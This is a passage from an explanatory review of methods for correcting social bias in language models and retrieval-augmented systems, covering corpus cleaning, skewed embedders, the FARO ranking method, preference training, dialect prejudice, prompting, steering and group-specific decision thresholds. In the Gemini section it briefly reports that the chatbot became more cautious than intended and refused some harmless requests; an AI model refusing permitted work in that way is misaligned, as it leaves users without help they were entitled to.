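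The risk is greatest for a company that uses one of its own models to write training examples for the next. Reading or filtering those examples might not reveal a bias in the model that wrote them. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced which data and testing that model directly. Testing would catch a hidden trait only if the tests cover it.

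## Correcting the retrieval corpus and the ranking

For most organisations, the retrieval corpus is the easiest data to change. A company that builds a RAG system on someone else's model usually can't edit the training data, but it can change its own documents or their ranking, and the next answer can reflect the change. Even retraining the embedder takes little compute. Kim and colleagues retrained each of their embedders in less than two hours on a single graphics processor.

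### Cleaning the corpus

The obvious correction is to remove the biased documents. In *No Free Lunch*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested three approaches: leaving the corpus unchecked, removing only well-known biases such as those about race and gender, and removing every kind of bias. The system retrieved five documents for each question.

One task was to predict whether a US student's reading score was high or low from a description of the student. To imitate an unchecked corpus, the researchers altered some of the student records, giving every girl in them a high score and every boy a low one. Without retrieval, Qwen3 8B predicted high scores for girls and boys at rates 6 percentage points apart. The gap was 18 points when a fifth of the records were altered and 45 points at the highest share tested.

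To test partial cleaning, the researchers kept biased documents about one attribute and used only fair ones about another. GPT-4o's answers about race still became more biased when the corpus contained biased documents about nationality or sexual orientation. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that stereotypes about one group can affect answers about another. The links between specific attributes are less reliable. In GPT-4o mini, biased documents about other attributes increased bias, and some scores improved. In Qwen3 8B, biased documents about gender identity raised the bias score for sexual orientation by 40 points and lowered the score for age by 31. All the changes for sexual orientation were multiples of ten points, so each probably depends on only a few answers.

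Fully cleaning the corpus didn't solve the problem either. The share of biased answers on BBQ, the test with ambiguous questions, still rose from 21.1% to 31.7% for GPT-4o and from 21.5% to 34.0% for GPT-4o mini. With an uncleaned corpus, the shares were about 34% and 33%, so cleaning helped GPT-4o slightly and GPT-4o mini not at all.

In one example, a model was asked which of two men, one Catholic and one Jewish, was behind a banking scam. The text didn't say, and without retrieval the model answered "Not known". When the system retrieved five stories, including one that contradicted the stereotype because a Jewish man was the victim of a scam, the model gave the stereotyped answer, "The Jewish man".

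Hu and colleagues think retrieved text makes a model more confident, and therefore more likely to pick an answer instead of responding "I don't know." GPT-4o gave 826 unbiased answers without retrieval, and 129 of them became biased with the cleaned corpus, while only 19 changed from biased to unbiased. Because the test counts these refusals as unbiased, a drop in refusals can reveal biases the model already had.

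Other models also refuse less when given documents. In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 2 9B refused 89% of political questions without a document and 15.5% with one. Part of that drop may come from the prompt, which told the model to answer "based on the CONTEXT". If the runs without documents used the same wording, refusing was sensible because the model had no context to answer from.

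The cleaned corpus was also unusual because it consisted of BBQ stories that contain enough information to answer the question, each followed by the correct answer. In the published examples, every retrieved story ends by naming a person or a group, so the model may have learned from five examples to always name someone. A better test would include documents whose correct answer is "unknown". The format is probably not the whole explanation, though, because ordinary Wikipedia passages also made Llama 3 8B guess more in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. Some of the stories also fit a stereotype, such as one about an obese student who doesn't understand a chemistry project, so they are hardly free of bias even though their answers are correct.

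GPT-4o is now several generations old. The study also covered some newer models, with mixed results. In the table, a BBQ score of zero means no bias, and the reading gap is the difference between girls and boys in predicted high scores.

| Model | BBQ score, no retrieval | BBQ score, cleaned corpus | Reading gap, no retrieval | Reading gap, cleaned corpus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2 | 7.4 | 0.0 points | 0.8 points |
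| Qwen3 8B | 2.6 | 12.3 | 5.9 points | 11.9 points |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 points | 12.1 points |

Qwen3 8B clearly got worse on both tests. The larger Qwen3 14B hardly changed on BBQ, but its reading scores got much worse. Llama 3.2 3B scored worse on BBQ with the cleaned corpus than with any corpus that included biased documents, which is another sign that the form of the documents mattered as well as their content.

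The reading results are harder to interpret because the "clean" records were the real ones. If the girls in them read better on average, a model that used the records well would predict high scores for more girls, and the gap would grow as the predictions became more accurate. Whether that counts as bias depends on the target distribution.

Hu and colleagues also tried two automatic ways of dealing with biased documents. With an unfair corpus, GPT-4o mini's replies scored 0.062 for toxicity. Filtering the corpus with commercial moderation software reduced this to between 0.051 and 0.055, still worse than without retrieval. Having another language model summarize the retrieved documents reduced it to 0.044, probably because the summaries left out most of the offensive content. But the answer then depends on what the summarizing model keeps. In the gender tests by Wu and colleagues, condensing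 the retrieved text made little difference.

### The cancelling condition

The linear relation that Kim and colleagues found between embedder bias $E_b$, model bias $L_b$ and sensitivity $s$ shows how far the documents must lean the other way to offset a model's bias. If we ignore the error term and set the output bias, $sE_b+L_b$, to zero, we get

$$E_b=-\frac{L_b}{s}$$

Suppose the model bias is 0.3 and the sensitivity is 0.5. The embedder bias must then be $-0.3/0.5=-0.6$. If every top-ranked document belongs to one of two groups, 80% of them must come from the group the model is biased against.

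The embedder bias can't go beyond -1 or 1, because at those values every top-ranked document already leans the same way. If the model bias were 0.7, the formula would give -1.4. The operator could at best retrieve only documents from the neglected group, which would leave an output bias of $0.7-0.5=0.2$. No retrieval setting can cancel the bias when the size of the model bias, positive or negative, exceeds the sensitivity.

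Ignoring the error term can be a serious mistake. For the political results, the next table compares the embedder bias calculated from the formula with the one that actually brought the output to zero. Negative scores are liberal and positive scores are conservative.

| Model | Embedder bias from the formula | Embedder bias that worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B | 1.42 (impossible) | 0.40 |
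| Llama 70B | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Llama 405B | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 9B | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.00 | -0.22 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.50 (impossible) | 0.53 |

Retrieval has to cancel the model's output bias with neutral documents, $L_b+\epsilon$, which was only about -0.24 for Llama 8B. Dividing 0.24 by the sensitivity of 0.60 gives the correct value, a moderate conservative lean of 0.40. Cancellation is impossible when the magnitude of $L_b+\epsilon$ exceeds the sensitivity. An operator who applied this limit to Llama 8B's bias without documents would wrongly conclude that retrieval couldn't correct it.

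To estimate the required embedder bias, the operator has to test the whole system with at least two retrieval settings. The measurements have to be especially precise for a model with low sensitivity to embedder bias. At a sensitivity of 0.1, like that of Gemma 27B, an error of 0.02 in the measured bias changes the required embedder bias by 0.2.

### Embedders trained with the opposite bias

Kim and colleagues produced these leans by retraining a small embedder with 109 million weights. For each training question, they collected relevant documents and trained the embedder to move the question's vector closer to the vectors of documents about women and away from those of documents about men. For politics, they trained it to favor conservative documents over liberal ones.

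Training of this kind can damage an embedder's ability to find relevant documents. The researchers limited the damage either by retraining only the last few layers or by averaging the retrained weights with the original ones:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{original}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{retrained}}$$

With $\lambda=0.3$, for example, the merged embedder is 30% of the way from the original to the retrained version. Light retraining was enough to reverse the bias. One of the resulting embedders cancelled the gender bias of Llama 405B, a model thousands of times its size.

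Cancelling gender bias had little effect on search quality. On a set of standard search tests, the original embedder scored 0.526 for the quality of its top result, and the embedders that cancelled gender bias scored between 0.519 and 0.528. Among the embedders that cancelled political bias, the lowest score was 0.481, for the one that worked with Llama 8B, a loss of about 9%. That loss applies to every search the system makes, including those with no political content.

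These corrections are specific to one answering model. Suppose a company tunes its embedder to a political bias of 0.53, which is right for Mistral, and later switches to Llama 405B. Llama 405B has a sensitivity of 1.00 and an output bias of -0.04 with neutral documents, so its output bias would be $1.00\times0.53-0.04=0.49$. With the original embedder, its output bias was -0.47. The company would have replaced a liberal bias with a conservative one about as large. Small changes to the corpus are less dangerous, since an embedder that worked for a balanced corpus still worked when the balance shifted slightly.

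The researchers tried two alternatives to retraining. Adjusting each question's vector toward "female" or "republican" also changed the bias, but it harmed search quality much more than retraining did. Choosing at random among the top three or eight documents barely changed the bias, because most of those documents had the same bias. Sampling from a balanced list would only make retrieval neutral, which was not enough to correct the bias in most of the models.

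Random sampling can still spread attention more evenly across groups, but it can also reduce accuracy. In *Stochastic Retrieval for Fairness–Accuracy Trade-offs in Clinical RAG*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to identify a hospital patient's main procedure from four options, giving it the procedures of similar patients as context. Accuracy was 80% without retrieved cases and 92% with the five closest ones. Sampling cases more randomly made the mix of retrieved patients more like the whole collection. But at the most random setting, accuracy with five cases was 78% for men and 80% for women, so retrieval no longer helped.

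Accuracy differed between groups by only about one percentage point under the ordinary ranking. Sampling therefore corrected an imbalance in whose records the system used, but had little inequality in accuracy to correct. Lunardi and colleagues found that milder randomness kept most of the benefit of retrieval, with accuracy between 87% and 89%.

### Controlling each position in the ranking

Zhao and colleagues extended the approach of Kim's team from one document to several, with a three-step method that changes the ranking without retraining the embedder.

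**Setting the mix at each position.** The researchers divide the corpus into two groups, such as liberal and conservative statements, and search each separately. For position $p$ in the prompt, the system draws from the conservative group with probability $m_p$ and from the liberal group otherwise. The average bias at that position is

$$E_b^p=2m_p-1$$

With a probability of 0.8, for example, the bias is 0.6.

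**Measuring each position's influence.** The researchers run the system with many combinations of these biases and record the output bias each time. With five positions and three settings for each, there are $3^5=243$ combinations. They then fit a weighted sum:

$$R_b=\sum_{p=1}^{k} w_p\,E_b^p+b$$

Here $k$ is the number of documents, $w_p$ is the influence of position $p$, and $b$ is the output bias that remains when every position is neutral. In the politics tests, the documents at the start had the most influence on Llama and Gemma, while influence was spread more evenly across positions for Qwen. Each position had less influence as the number of documents grew. In the gender tests, a few positions had negative weights, so moving a document about a woman into one of those positions made the answers lean slightly more toward men.

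The researchers tested four models on two kinds of bias with two, three or five documents, which makes 24 settings. They report that the weighted sum predicted the output bias of unseen combinations in 17 of them, but don't define what counts as a success. For politics, the weighted sum explained between 90% and 99% of the variation in combinations left out of the fitting. The worst result was 40%, for Gemma on gender with five documents. Gemma also refused more than half of those questions under ordinary retrieval, and a refusal scores zero whatever the documents contain.

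**Choosing the documents.** The last step is an algorithm called FARO, which trades relevance against predicted bias. For each question, it considers the 20 most relevant documents and gives document $i$ in position $p$ the score

$$\text{relevance}_i-\frac{\mu}{|Q|}\,w_p\,a_i$$

where $a_i$ is 1 for one group and -1 for the other, $|Q|$ is the number of questions, and $\mu$ sets the direction and strength of the correction. A standard method then finds the assignment of documents to positions with the highest total score. Because $\mu$ is fixed in advance, the algorithm can handle each question separately, which keeps it fast for large collections. It repeats this for 81 values of $\mu$ and keeps the most relevant selection whose predicted output bias is within 0.1 of zero.

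Suppose there are 200 questions, $\mu$ is -10 and the first position has a weight of 0.5. Every document about a woman then gains $(10/200)\times0.5=0.025$ in its score for that position, and every document about a man loses the same amount. If the best document about a man has a relevance of 0.82 and the best one about a woman has 0.80, their scores become 0.795 and 0.825, and the document about the woman takes the position. If its relevance were only 0.70, the document about the man would stay first. FARO therefore makes its changes on the questions where they reduce relevance the least.

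The table shows some of the results from running the corrected systems. Relevance is 1 if the system uses the most relevant of the 20 candidates and 0 if it uses the least relevant.

| Test | Model | Documents | Bias before | Bias after | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politics | Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | -0.25 | 0.04 | 0.999 |
| Politics | Qwen 2.5 7B | 3 | -0.47 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Politics | Gemma 2 9B | 3 | -0.18 | -0.14 | 1.00 |
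| Gender | Qwen 2.5 7B | 2 | -0.76 | -0.02 | 0.83 |
| Gender | Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | -0.66 | -0.13 | 0.99 |
| Gender | Gemma 2 9B | 5 | -0.42 | -0.25 | 0.97 |

The measured bias ended up within 0.1 of zero in 17 of the 24 settings. In the other seven, it was further from zero than predicted. For Gemma on politics, FARO kept almost exactly the most relevant documents, presumably because the weighted sum wrongly predicted that the bias was already within the limit.

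Correcting gender bias generally reduced relevance more, because about three quarters of the biographies in the corpus were of men. The documents were also the main source of gender bias. Llama scored only -0.07 without retrieval but -0.80 with the top-ranked document. Adding biographies of women would address that source directly and give FARO more good candidates to choose from.

All these tests use questions with two answers that the researchers consider equally good, and documents that they can sort into two groups. Few real corpora come with labels for such groups. The target is also an average over all questions, so a system that gives a liberal answer to half of its political questions and a conservative answer to the rest scores zero bias, even though every user gets a one-sided answer.

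### Does skewed retrieval mislead readers?

Many RAG systems show their sources so that readers can check the answer, but deliberately skewed retrieval can mislead those readers. To cancel Mistral's liberal bias, the embedder needs a conservative bias of 0.53. If every document leans one way or the other, about 77% of the top-ranked documents will then be conservative. A reader who checks the sources for many questions could reasonably conclude that most of the relevant writing is conservative, when the proportion was chosen to offset the model's bias. Someone who reads only the sources gets the skew without the model bias it was meant to cancel.

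One reply is that the ordinary ranking isn't neutral either. The original embedder that Kim's team used had a political bias of -0.43 on their test corpus, so its readers already saw mostly liberal documents. This is a good argument for correcting the ranking to neutral, but not for skewing it in the opposite direction.

Another reply is that the skew does little harm when many answers are equally correct. If someone asks for a famous athlete, a biography of Simone Biles is as good a source as one of a male champion, and neither leaves the reader with a false belief. The reply is much weaker for a question about gun control, where readers may treat the number of sources on each side as a sign of the state of the debate. High relevance scores don't help much here, since they measure how well a document matches the question, not the quality of its evidence.

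An operator could also tell readers about the adjustment, or show them a balanced list of sources while giving the model a skewed one. Disclosure is honest, but readers can't easily correct for a skew of unknown size. A separate list would defeat the purpose of citing sources, because readers would be checking documents the answer wasn't based on.

Because the model weights documents by position, reordering them can also correct its bias. Suppose a model receives two documents, with a weight of 0.5 on the first position and 0.2 on the second, and has an output bias of -0.3 when both are neutral. Putting a conservative document (+1) first and a liberal one (-1) second gives $0.5-0.2-0.3=0$. This cancels the bias while still showing the reader one source from each side. FARO can already reorder documents this way without lowering its relevance score, because that score ignores their order.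 That may be how it corrected Llama's political bias while keeping 99.9% of the relevance.

Reordering works only if some positions matter much more than others. If both positions had a weight of 0.35, the two documents would cancel each other in either order and leave the bias at -0.3. The operator would then have to choose between showing readers a skewed set of sources and correcting the bias outside retrieval.

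## Correcting the model's outputs

An operator can adjust a model's outputs with prompts, steering, decision thresholds or filters, without changing the documents or their ranking. Preference training is a form of post-training that changes the weights, but this section covers it because developers use it to get different answers from a model that has already learned from skewed data.

### Preference training

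In preference training, people or another model compare two answers to the same question, and software adjusts the weights to favor the better one. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes this loss for each pair:

$$L=-\ln\sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{p(y^+)}{p_0(y^+)}-\ln\frac{p(y^-)}{p_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here $p(y^+)$ and $p(y^-)$ are the probabilities the model gives to the preferred and rejected answers, and $p_0$ is the probability before this training. The constant $\beta$ controls how closely the model sticks to its original behaviour, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, and it keeps falling past an even split between them.

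*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with other methods on questions such as whether women or men often have difficulty paying back a loan. The table shows the gap between the probabilities of the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers. A gap of 0 means both are equally likely, and a gap of 1 means the model always gives the same kind of answer.

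| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Phi-3 Mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 0.560 | 0.614 | 0.418 |
| Extra prompting when the model answers | 0.414 | 0.412 | 0.366 |
| DPO | 0.510 | 0.531 | 0.383 |
| Standard unlearning | 0.390 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| Unlearning with a penalty on the gap | 0.059 | 0.092 | 0.029 |

DPO hardly narrowed the gap, even though the anti-stereotyped answer was preferred in every training pair. Standard unlearning, which makes stereotyped answers less likely and the alternatives more likely, overshot in Gemma and Phi, which then gave almost only anti-stereotyped answers. The researchers' method, FACU (fairness-aware concept unlearning), adds a penalty equal to the squared difference between the two probabilities, which is zero only when they are equal. Without the penalty, the two smaller models often overshot again.

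The explicit target therefore seems to explain most of FACU's advantage, although a stronger DPO setting might have closed more of the gap. FACU also reduced gender bias on BBQ and CrowS-Pairs, which were not in its training data.

The target can be real-world statistics instead of an even split. Shrestha and Srinivasan retrained two small Llama models to minimize their distance from US labour statistics. On occupations left out of the training, that distance fell by 50 to 62%.

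### Prejudice about dialects

Preference training can also teach a model to avoid open prejudice while leaving a hidden form in place. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues demonstrated this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (*Nature*, 2024). Without mentioning race, they showed language models short texts in African American Language and texts with the same meaning in standard American English, then asked what the writer was like.

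The models associated the dialect with traits such as laziness and ignorance, and they matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, they convicted about 69% of the dialect speakers and 62% of the others. In hypothetical murder cases, they chose the death penalty for about 28% of the dialect speakers and 23% of the others.

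When the researchers asked about Black people directly, models trained on human feedback described them much more positively than earlier models did, but that training had little effect on the prejudice against the dialect. This is probably because people who rate answers notice an insult to Black people, but can't see from a single job suggestion that the model would have suggested a better job to someone who wrote differently.

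Newer models show similar prejudice in German. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested seven regional dialects. Every model tested associated dialect speakers with negative traits and was biased against them in decisions. Stating that someone spoke a dialect increased the bias more than writing in the dialect did, the opposite of the pattern for race in the American study. This may be because developers trained models to be careful about race but not about German dialects.

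The German results don't show how current models treat African American Language. In both studies the models also had little other information, so, as with the Chilean surnames, the effect might be much smaller for an applicant with a full file of relevant evidence.

### Instructions in the prompt

An instruction is the easiest correction to make, and anyone who uses a model can write one. In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple compared several kinds of instruction. Their main test, WinoBias, has 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. In a sentence like "The carpenter called the nurse because she was late", the model has to identify who was late.

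For each of 40 occupations, the researchers calculated how much more often the model chose it with one pronoun than with the other. The bias score is the average size of this difference, so 0% is ideal. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B. The accuracy column covers only sentences with one correct answer.

| Prompt | Bias score | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 27.8% | 94.9% |
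| Irrelevant sentence, such as "all people are alive" | 28.9% | 95.3% |
| Instruction to avoid bias | 25.8% | 94.2% |
| Explain possible stereotypes, then answer | 29.0% | 94.0% |
| Answer, then reconsider | 29.6% | 93.6% |
| Take on a fair-minded role, then reflect | 28.6% | 93.8% |
| Answer with neutral placeholders first | 5.7% | 90.3% |
| Claim that "all" people in each job defy the stereotype | 18.1% | 87.9% |
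| Claim that "most" people in each job defy the stereotype | 9.3% | 96.0% |

A plain instruction lowered the bias score by two points, and asking the model to reconsider raised it slightly. Adding irrelevant sentences changed the score by about one point, so changes this small are weak evidence that a prompt affects bias. Using placeholders lowered the score much more but made the model somewhat less accurate.

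Reversing the stereotypes, for example by claiming that all flutists are men, also lowered the score. But the "all" version partly replaced one bias with its opposite, leaving the model much more accurate on sentences that contradict a stereotype (95.4%) than on sentences that fit one (80.5%).

No method worked consistently across models. The researchers measured this by correlating each model's pattern of bias across occupations before and after prompting. With placeholders, the correlation fell to 0.69 in Llama 3 8B but stayed between 0.88 and 0.95 in the other three models. Reversed stereotypes inverted the pattern in Llama 3 70B, with a correlation of -0.80, but the correlation was still 0.87 in Falcon 40B.

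A correction can reduce bias even when the correlation stays high, because the correlation reflects the pattern of the bias across jobs, not its strength. In another experiment, a prompt with 100 examples that contradicted stereotypes lowered Llama 3 8B's score to 15.1%, but the correlation was still 0.91. There is therefore stronger evidence that prompts leave the same jobs the most stereotyped than that they can't reduce the bias.

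Sivakumar and colleagues found the same pattern after ordinary training on instructions, which lowered the score from 40.9% to 34.1% in Mistral 7B and from 30.9% to 29.5% in Falcon 40B, with correlations of at least 0.98. This fits the evidence that post-training preserves a model's internal bias mechanisms. However, all these models are old, and the strongest, Llama 3 70B, scored 9.9% without correction. The researchers suspect that models with better reasoning respond better to such prompts, but four models are too few to establish that.

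### Steering signals and word probabilities

Activation steering acts inside the model. In one version, a researcher records the model's internal signals for pairs such as "He is" and "She is" and subtracts one from the other. The main direction that these differences share becomes a gender direction $v$ with a length of 1. While the model writes, software removes the part of each signal $h$ that lies along it:

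$$h'=h-\alpha\,(h\cdot v)\,v$$

With $\alpha=1$, the removal is complete. A signal of $(3,4)$ and a direction of $(1,0)$ would give $(0,4)$.

An operator can also change the word probabilities directly. If a model gives "he" 90% and "she" 10% after "the engineer said", multiplying the weight of "she" by nine makes the two equally likely. But the same multiplier adds errors when the context already indicates the right pronoun. If the text has introduced the engineer as John, and the model gives "he" 99% and "she" 1%, the multiplier raises "she" to $0.09/(0.99+0.09)$, or about 8%, so the model refers to John as "she" about eight times as often.

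Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, looked for side effects of another kind, on biases that nobody had targeted. They applied four methods to ten models with 1 to 7 billion weights, aiming each time at one of four types of bias: race, gender, religion or profession. After each of the 160 corrections, they measured all four types with StereoSet. Their main score rewards both balance and coherence:

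$$\text{score}=C\times\frac{\min(S,\,100-S)}{50}$$

$C$ is the percentage of cases in which the model ranks a sensible continuation above an unrelated one, and $S$ is the percentage in which it ranks the stereotyped continuation above the anti-stereotyped one. A model with a $C$ of 90 and an $S$ of 60 scores 72.

The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of cases. Scores for the other biases got significantly worse in 31.5% of the tests. Corrections aimed at profession bias lowered the profession score by 3.2 points on average. Because the score includes coherence, some of these declines may reflect less coherent language rather than stronger stereotypes.

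The next table looks at stereotyping alone, with 40 runs for each method.

| Method | What it changes | Runs in which the targeted stereotype score fell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering in one layer | Internal signals | 35.0% |
| Steering in the last five layers | Internal signals | 42.5% |
| Instruction with examples | Prompt | 45.0% |
| BiasEdit | Weights | 72.5% |

The three methods that leave the weights alone lowered the score no more often than random changes would, which is about half the time. BiasEdit did better, but training on StereoSet examples may have inflated its result. BiasEdit also had the widest range of effects, and in one case coherence fell by more than 20%.

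Chand and colleagues attribute the spillover to entangled concepts, since text about religion, for instance, is often also about ethnicity and gender roles. That is plausible, but some of the spillover on the religion test is probably noise, because the test has only 78 items and one changed answer moves the stereotype score by 1.3 points. Steering can still work elsewhere, as it did against toxicity in the 4chan experiment, but an operator who uses it against one bias needs to test for others.

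### Filters, rewriters and the Gemini images

A filter blocks a finished answer that fails a check, while a rewriter sends it back for changes. Both can catch a slur or an explicit stereotype, but neither can detect a skew that exists only across many answers, such as 90 male heroes in 100 stories about engineers. A system could count the male and female heroes and change some of the stories, but someone would have to decide which prompts should get an even split.

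Google's correction for bias in its Gemini chatbot did not take that question into account, and the chatbot produced historically inaccurate images. In February 2024, users who asked for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 received images of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Requests for America's founding fathers produced similar results. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people about three weeks after launching the feature.

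Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, publicly gave two reasons for the image generator's errors. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, because image generators often depict mostly one group, but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google brought back images of people in August 2024 with a newer image model, at first only for paying users.

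A varied set of people is a reasonable target for "a software engineer", but the target for a soldier in a particular army and year should come from the historical record. Google didn't explain how much of the tuning was in the weights and how much was in instructions or rewritten prompts. Either way, the error is the same as raising the probability of "she" for John the engineer. The episode is evidence against applying one target to every request, but it doesn't show that Google was wrong to correct the original skew.

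### Separate thresholds for different groups

Decisions are easier to correct than prose because a system usually makes them by computing a score and accepting everyone above a threshold. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) showed how to adjust such a system without retraining it. In lending, the paper's main criterion, equal opportunity, requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to.

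Suppose a bank has these applicants:

| Credit score | Group A: would repay | Group A: would default | Group B: would repay | Group B: would default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 700 or more | 60 | 5 | 30 | 3 |
| 600 to 699 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 9 |
| 500 to 599 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 28 |
| Below 500 | 5 | 25 | 20 | 40 |

With a threshold of 600 for everyone, 80 of the 100 reliable borrowers in group A get a loan, compared with 50 of 100 in group B. Lowering group B's threshold to 500 raises its figure to 80 but also approves 28 more people who would default. Half of the defaulters in group B would then get a loan, compared with a quarter in group A, another example of the conflict between fairness measures. A stricter criterion, equalized odds, requires the groups to have the same approval rate among reliable borrowers and the same rate among defaulters. To meet it, the bank may have to choose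 by lottery among people with middling scores.

The bank must know each applicant's group when it decides, because a score of 550 now qualifies an applicant for a loan in group B but not in group A. If the bank had to guess the group from names, it would apply the wrong threshold to some people.

Hardt and colleagues calculated the cost of several rules using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. They assumed that a lender breaks even on a group of borrowers when 82% of them don't default.

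| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
| --- | --- |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Equal approval rates | 69.8% |

Among people who would not have defaulted, Black people were much less likely to qualify under a single threshold than white or Asian people. Equal opportunity removed that difference and reduced profit by about 7%. The researchers consider it fair for the lender to bear this cost because the lender, unlike the applicants, can reduce it by collecting better information.

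They prove a limitation of their own criterion. A score that penalizes people for their race can produce the same statistics as a score that depends only on wealth, where wealth differs by race, so a test that uses only scores, groups and outcomes can't tell them apart. They also warn that the recorded outcomes may themselves be biased.

### When a fairness rule can undo biased data

Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that equal opportunity, a fairness rule they applied as a constraint during training, can in some cases produce the right decisions even from badly biased records.

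Suppose 750 job applicants belong to group A and 250 to group B, and half of each group look promising on paper. Of the promising applicants, 80% would do well in the job, compared with 20% of the others. But four fifths of the people in group B who would do well are missing from the company's records.

| | Would do well | Would not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group A, promising | 300 | 75 |
| Group A, others | 75 | 300 |
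| Group B, promising, in reality | 100 | 25 |
| Group B, others, in reality | 25 | 100 |
| Group B, promising, in the records | 20 | 25 |
| Group B, others, in the records | 5 | 100 |

Ordinary training minimizes mistakes on the records. In group B, accepting only the promising people would cause 30 mistakes (25 wrong acceptances and 5 wrong rejections). Rejecting everyone would cause 25, so the model rejects the whole group.

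If the model must accept the same share of successful people in both groups, it can reject everyone in group B only by also rejecting everyone in group A, which would cause 400 mistakes. Accepting the promising applicants in both groups causes only 180 mistakes and accepts 80% of the successful people in each group (300 of 375 and 20 of 25). The model therefore learns the rule that is best in reality.

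For this kind of missing data, the method works when

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta)+r\,[(1-\eta)\beta-\eta]>0$$

where $r$ is group B's share of the applicants, $\eta$ is the share of people who turn out differently from what their application suggests, and $\beta$ is the share of successful people in group B who remain in the records. In the example, the left side is $0.75\times0.6+0.25\times(0.16-0.2)=0.44$. The condition always holds if group B is a minority and $\eta$ is below one third. If group B made up half the applicants, with $\eta$ at 0.4 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the left side would be -0.07, and the model would reject everyone in both groups.

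Under similar conditions, equal opportunity also works if managers have recorded some of group B's successes as failures. Other remedies fail more easily. In the example, only 30% of group B look promising in the records, so a rule requiring equal acceptance rates would push the model to accept unpromising people from group B or reject promising ones from group A.

Reweighing fails when two errors cancel out in a group's success rate. Suppose 200 of 800 people in group B would do well, and their applications perfectly identify them. The records are missing 400 of the other 600 people, and managers wrongly mark 100 of the 200 good workers as failures. The records then show 100 successes among 400 people, which matches the true rate of 25%. If group A has the same rate, reweighing finds nothing to correct, even though half of group B's good workers are recorded as failures.

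The proof rests on assumptions that may not hold:

- Both groups must have the same true share of promising people and the same amount of noise. This is close to the "we're all equal" assumption, and biased records can't confirm it.
- The bias must hit successful people in group B at random. If managers mostly overlooked those with career breaks, the accepted share of successful people in the records would no longer match the true one.
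- The mathematics assumes unlimited data, while real records on a small group may be few.

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution, provided that the most accurate rule is fair and robust, though that rule's fairness is often the point in dispute.

In the job example, separate thresholds would work too. Group B's promising applicants still have a recorded success rate of 44%, compared with 5% for the group's other applicants, so lowering the group's threshold from 50% to 40% would accept the right people. But suppose the application form asked nothing that separates promising people in group B from the rest. Everyone in the group would then get the same score, 17%, and any threshold would accept all of them or none. A lottery could equalize the acceptance rates, but it wouldn't identify the people who would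 do well. Changing a threshold can't supply information missing from the data, and Hardt and colleagues advise using their method only when better data is no longer an option.

### Correcting the weights, the data and the answers

Arzaghi and colleagues also tested corrections at three levels on the same decisions. They turned records about people into short descriptions and fine-tuned language models on them to predict, for example, who had a job or earned more than $50,000. The corrections were FACU, which changes the weights before fine-tuning; CDA, which adds a copy of each fine-tuning record with the sex changed; and self-debiasing, which prompts the model to revise its answer.

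The table shows how much error rates differed between women and men, so lower is fairer.

| Task and model | None | FACU | CDA | Self-debiasing | FACU and CDA | FACU and self-debiasing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employment, Llama | 0.275 | 0.265 | 0.275 | 0.198 | 0.255 | 0.159 |
| Employment, Gemma | 0.258 | 0.244 | 0.256 | 0.284 | 0.244 | 0.240 |
| Employment, Phi | 0.318 | 0.288 | 0.297 | 0.336 | 0.280 | 0.443 |
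| Income, Llama | 0.300 | 0.280 | 0.298 | 0.280 | 0.286 | 0.229 |
| Income, Gemma | 0.315 | 0.280 | 0.315 | 0.300 | 0.280 | 0.325 |
| Income, Phi | 0.399 | 0.362 | 0.305 | 0.367 | 0.295 | 0.374 |

FACU helped in all six rows, though usually by only a few hundredths. Self-debiasing had the largest single effect on Llama's employment predictions but made Gemma's and Phi's less fair. In every row, a combination had the lowest score or tied for it, but the best combination varied. Adding self-debiasing to FACU gave Llama its fairest results but Phi its worst result on employment.

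On a third task, which used a small set of German credit records, FACU raised Llama's score from 0.130 to 0.240, while self-debiasing alone lowered it to 0.013. Each figure is an average of only three train-test splits, so small differences could be due to chance. Across all the tests, FACU improved scores by a statistically significant amount, but self-debiasing did not.

FACU achieved near-perfect balance on the loan questions, but decisions improved only modestly. The fine-tuning records contain their own differences between women and men, which a correction made before fine-tuning does not remove. As with the employment statistics, some of these differences may be real.

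### Political even-handedness

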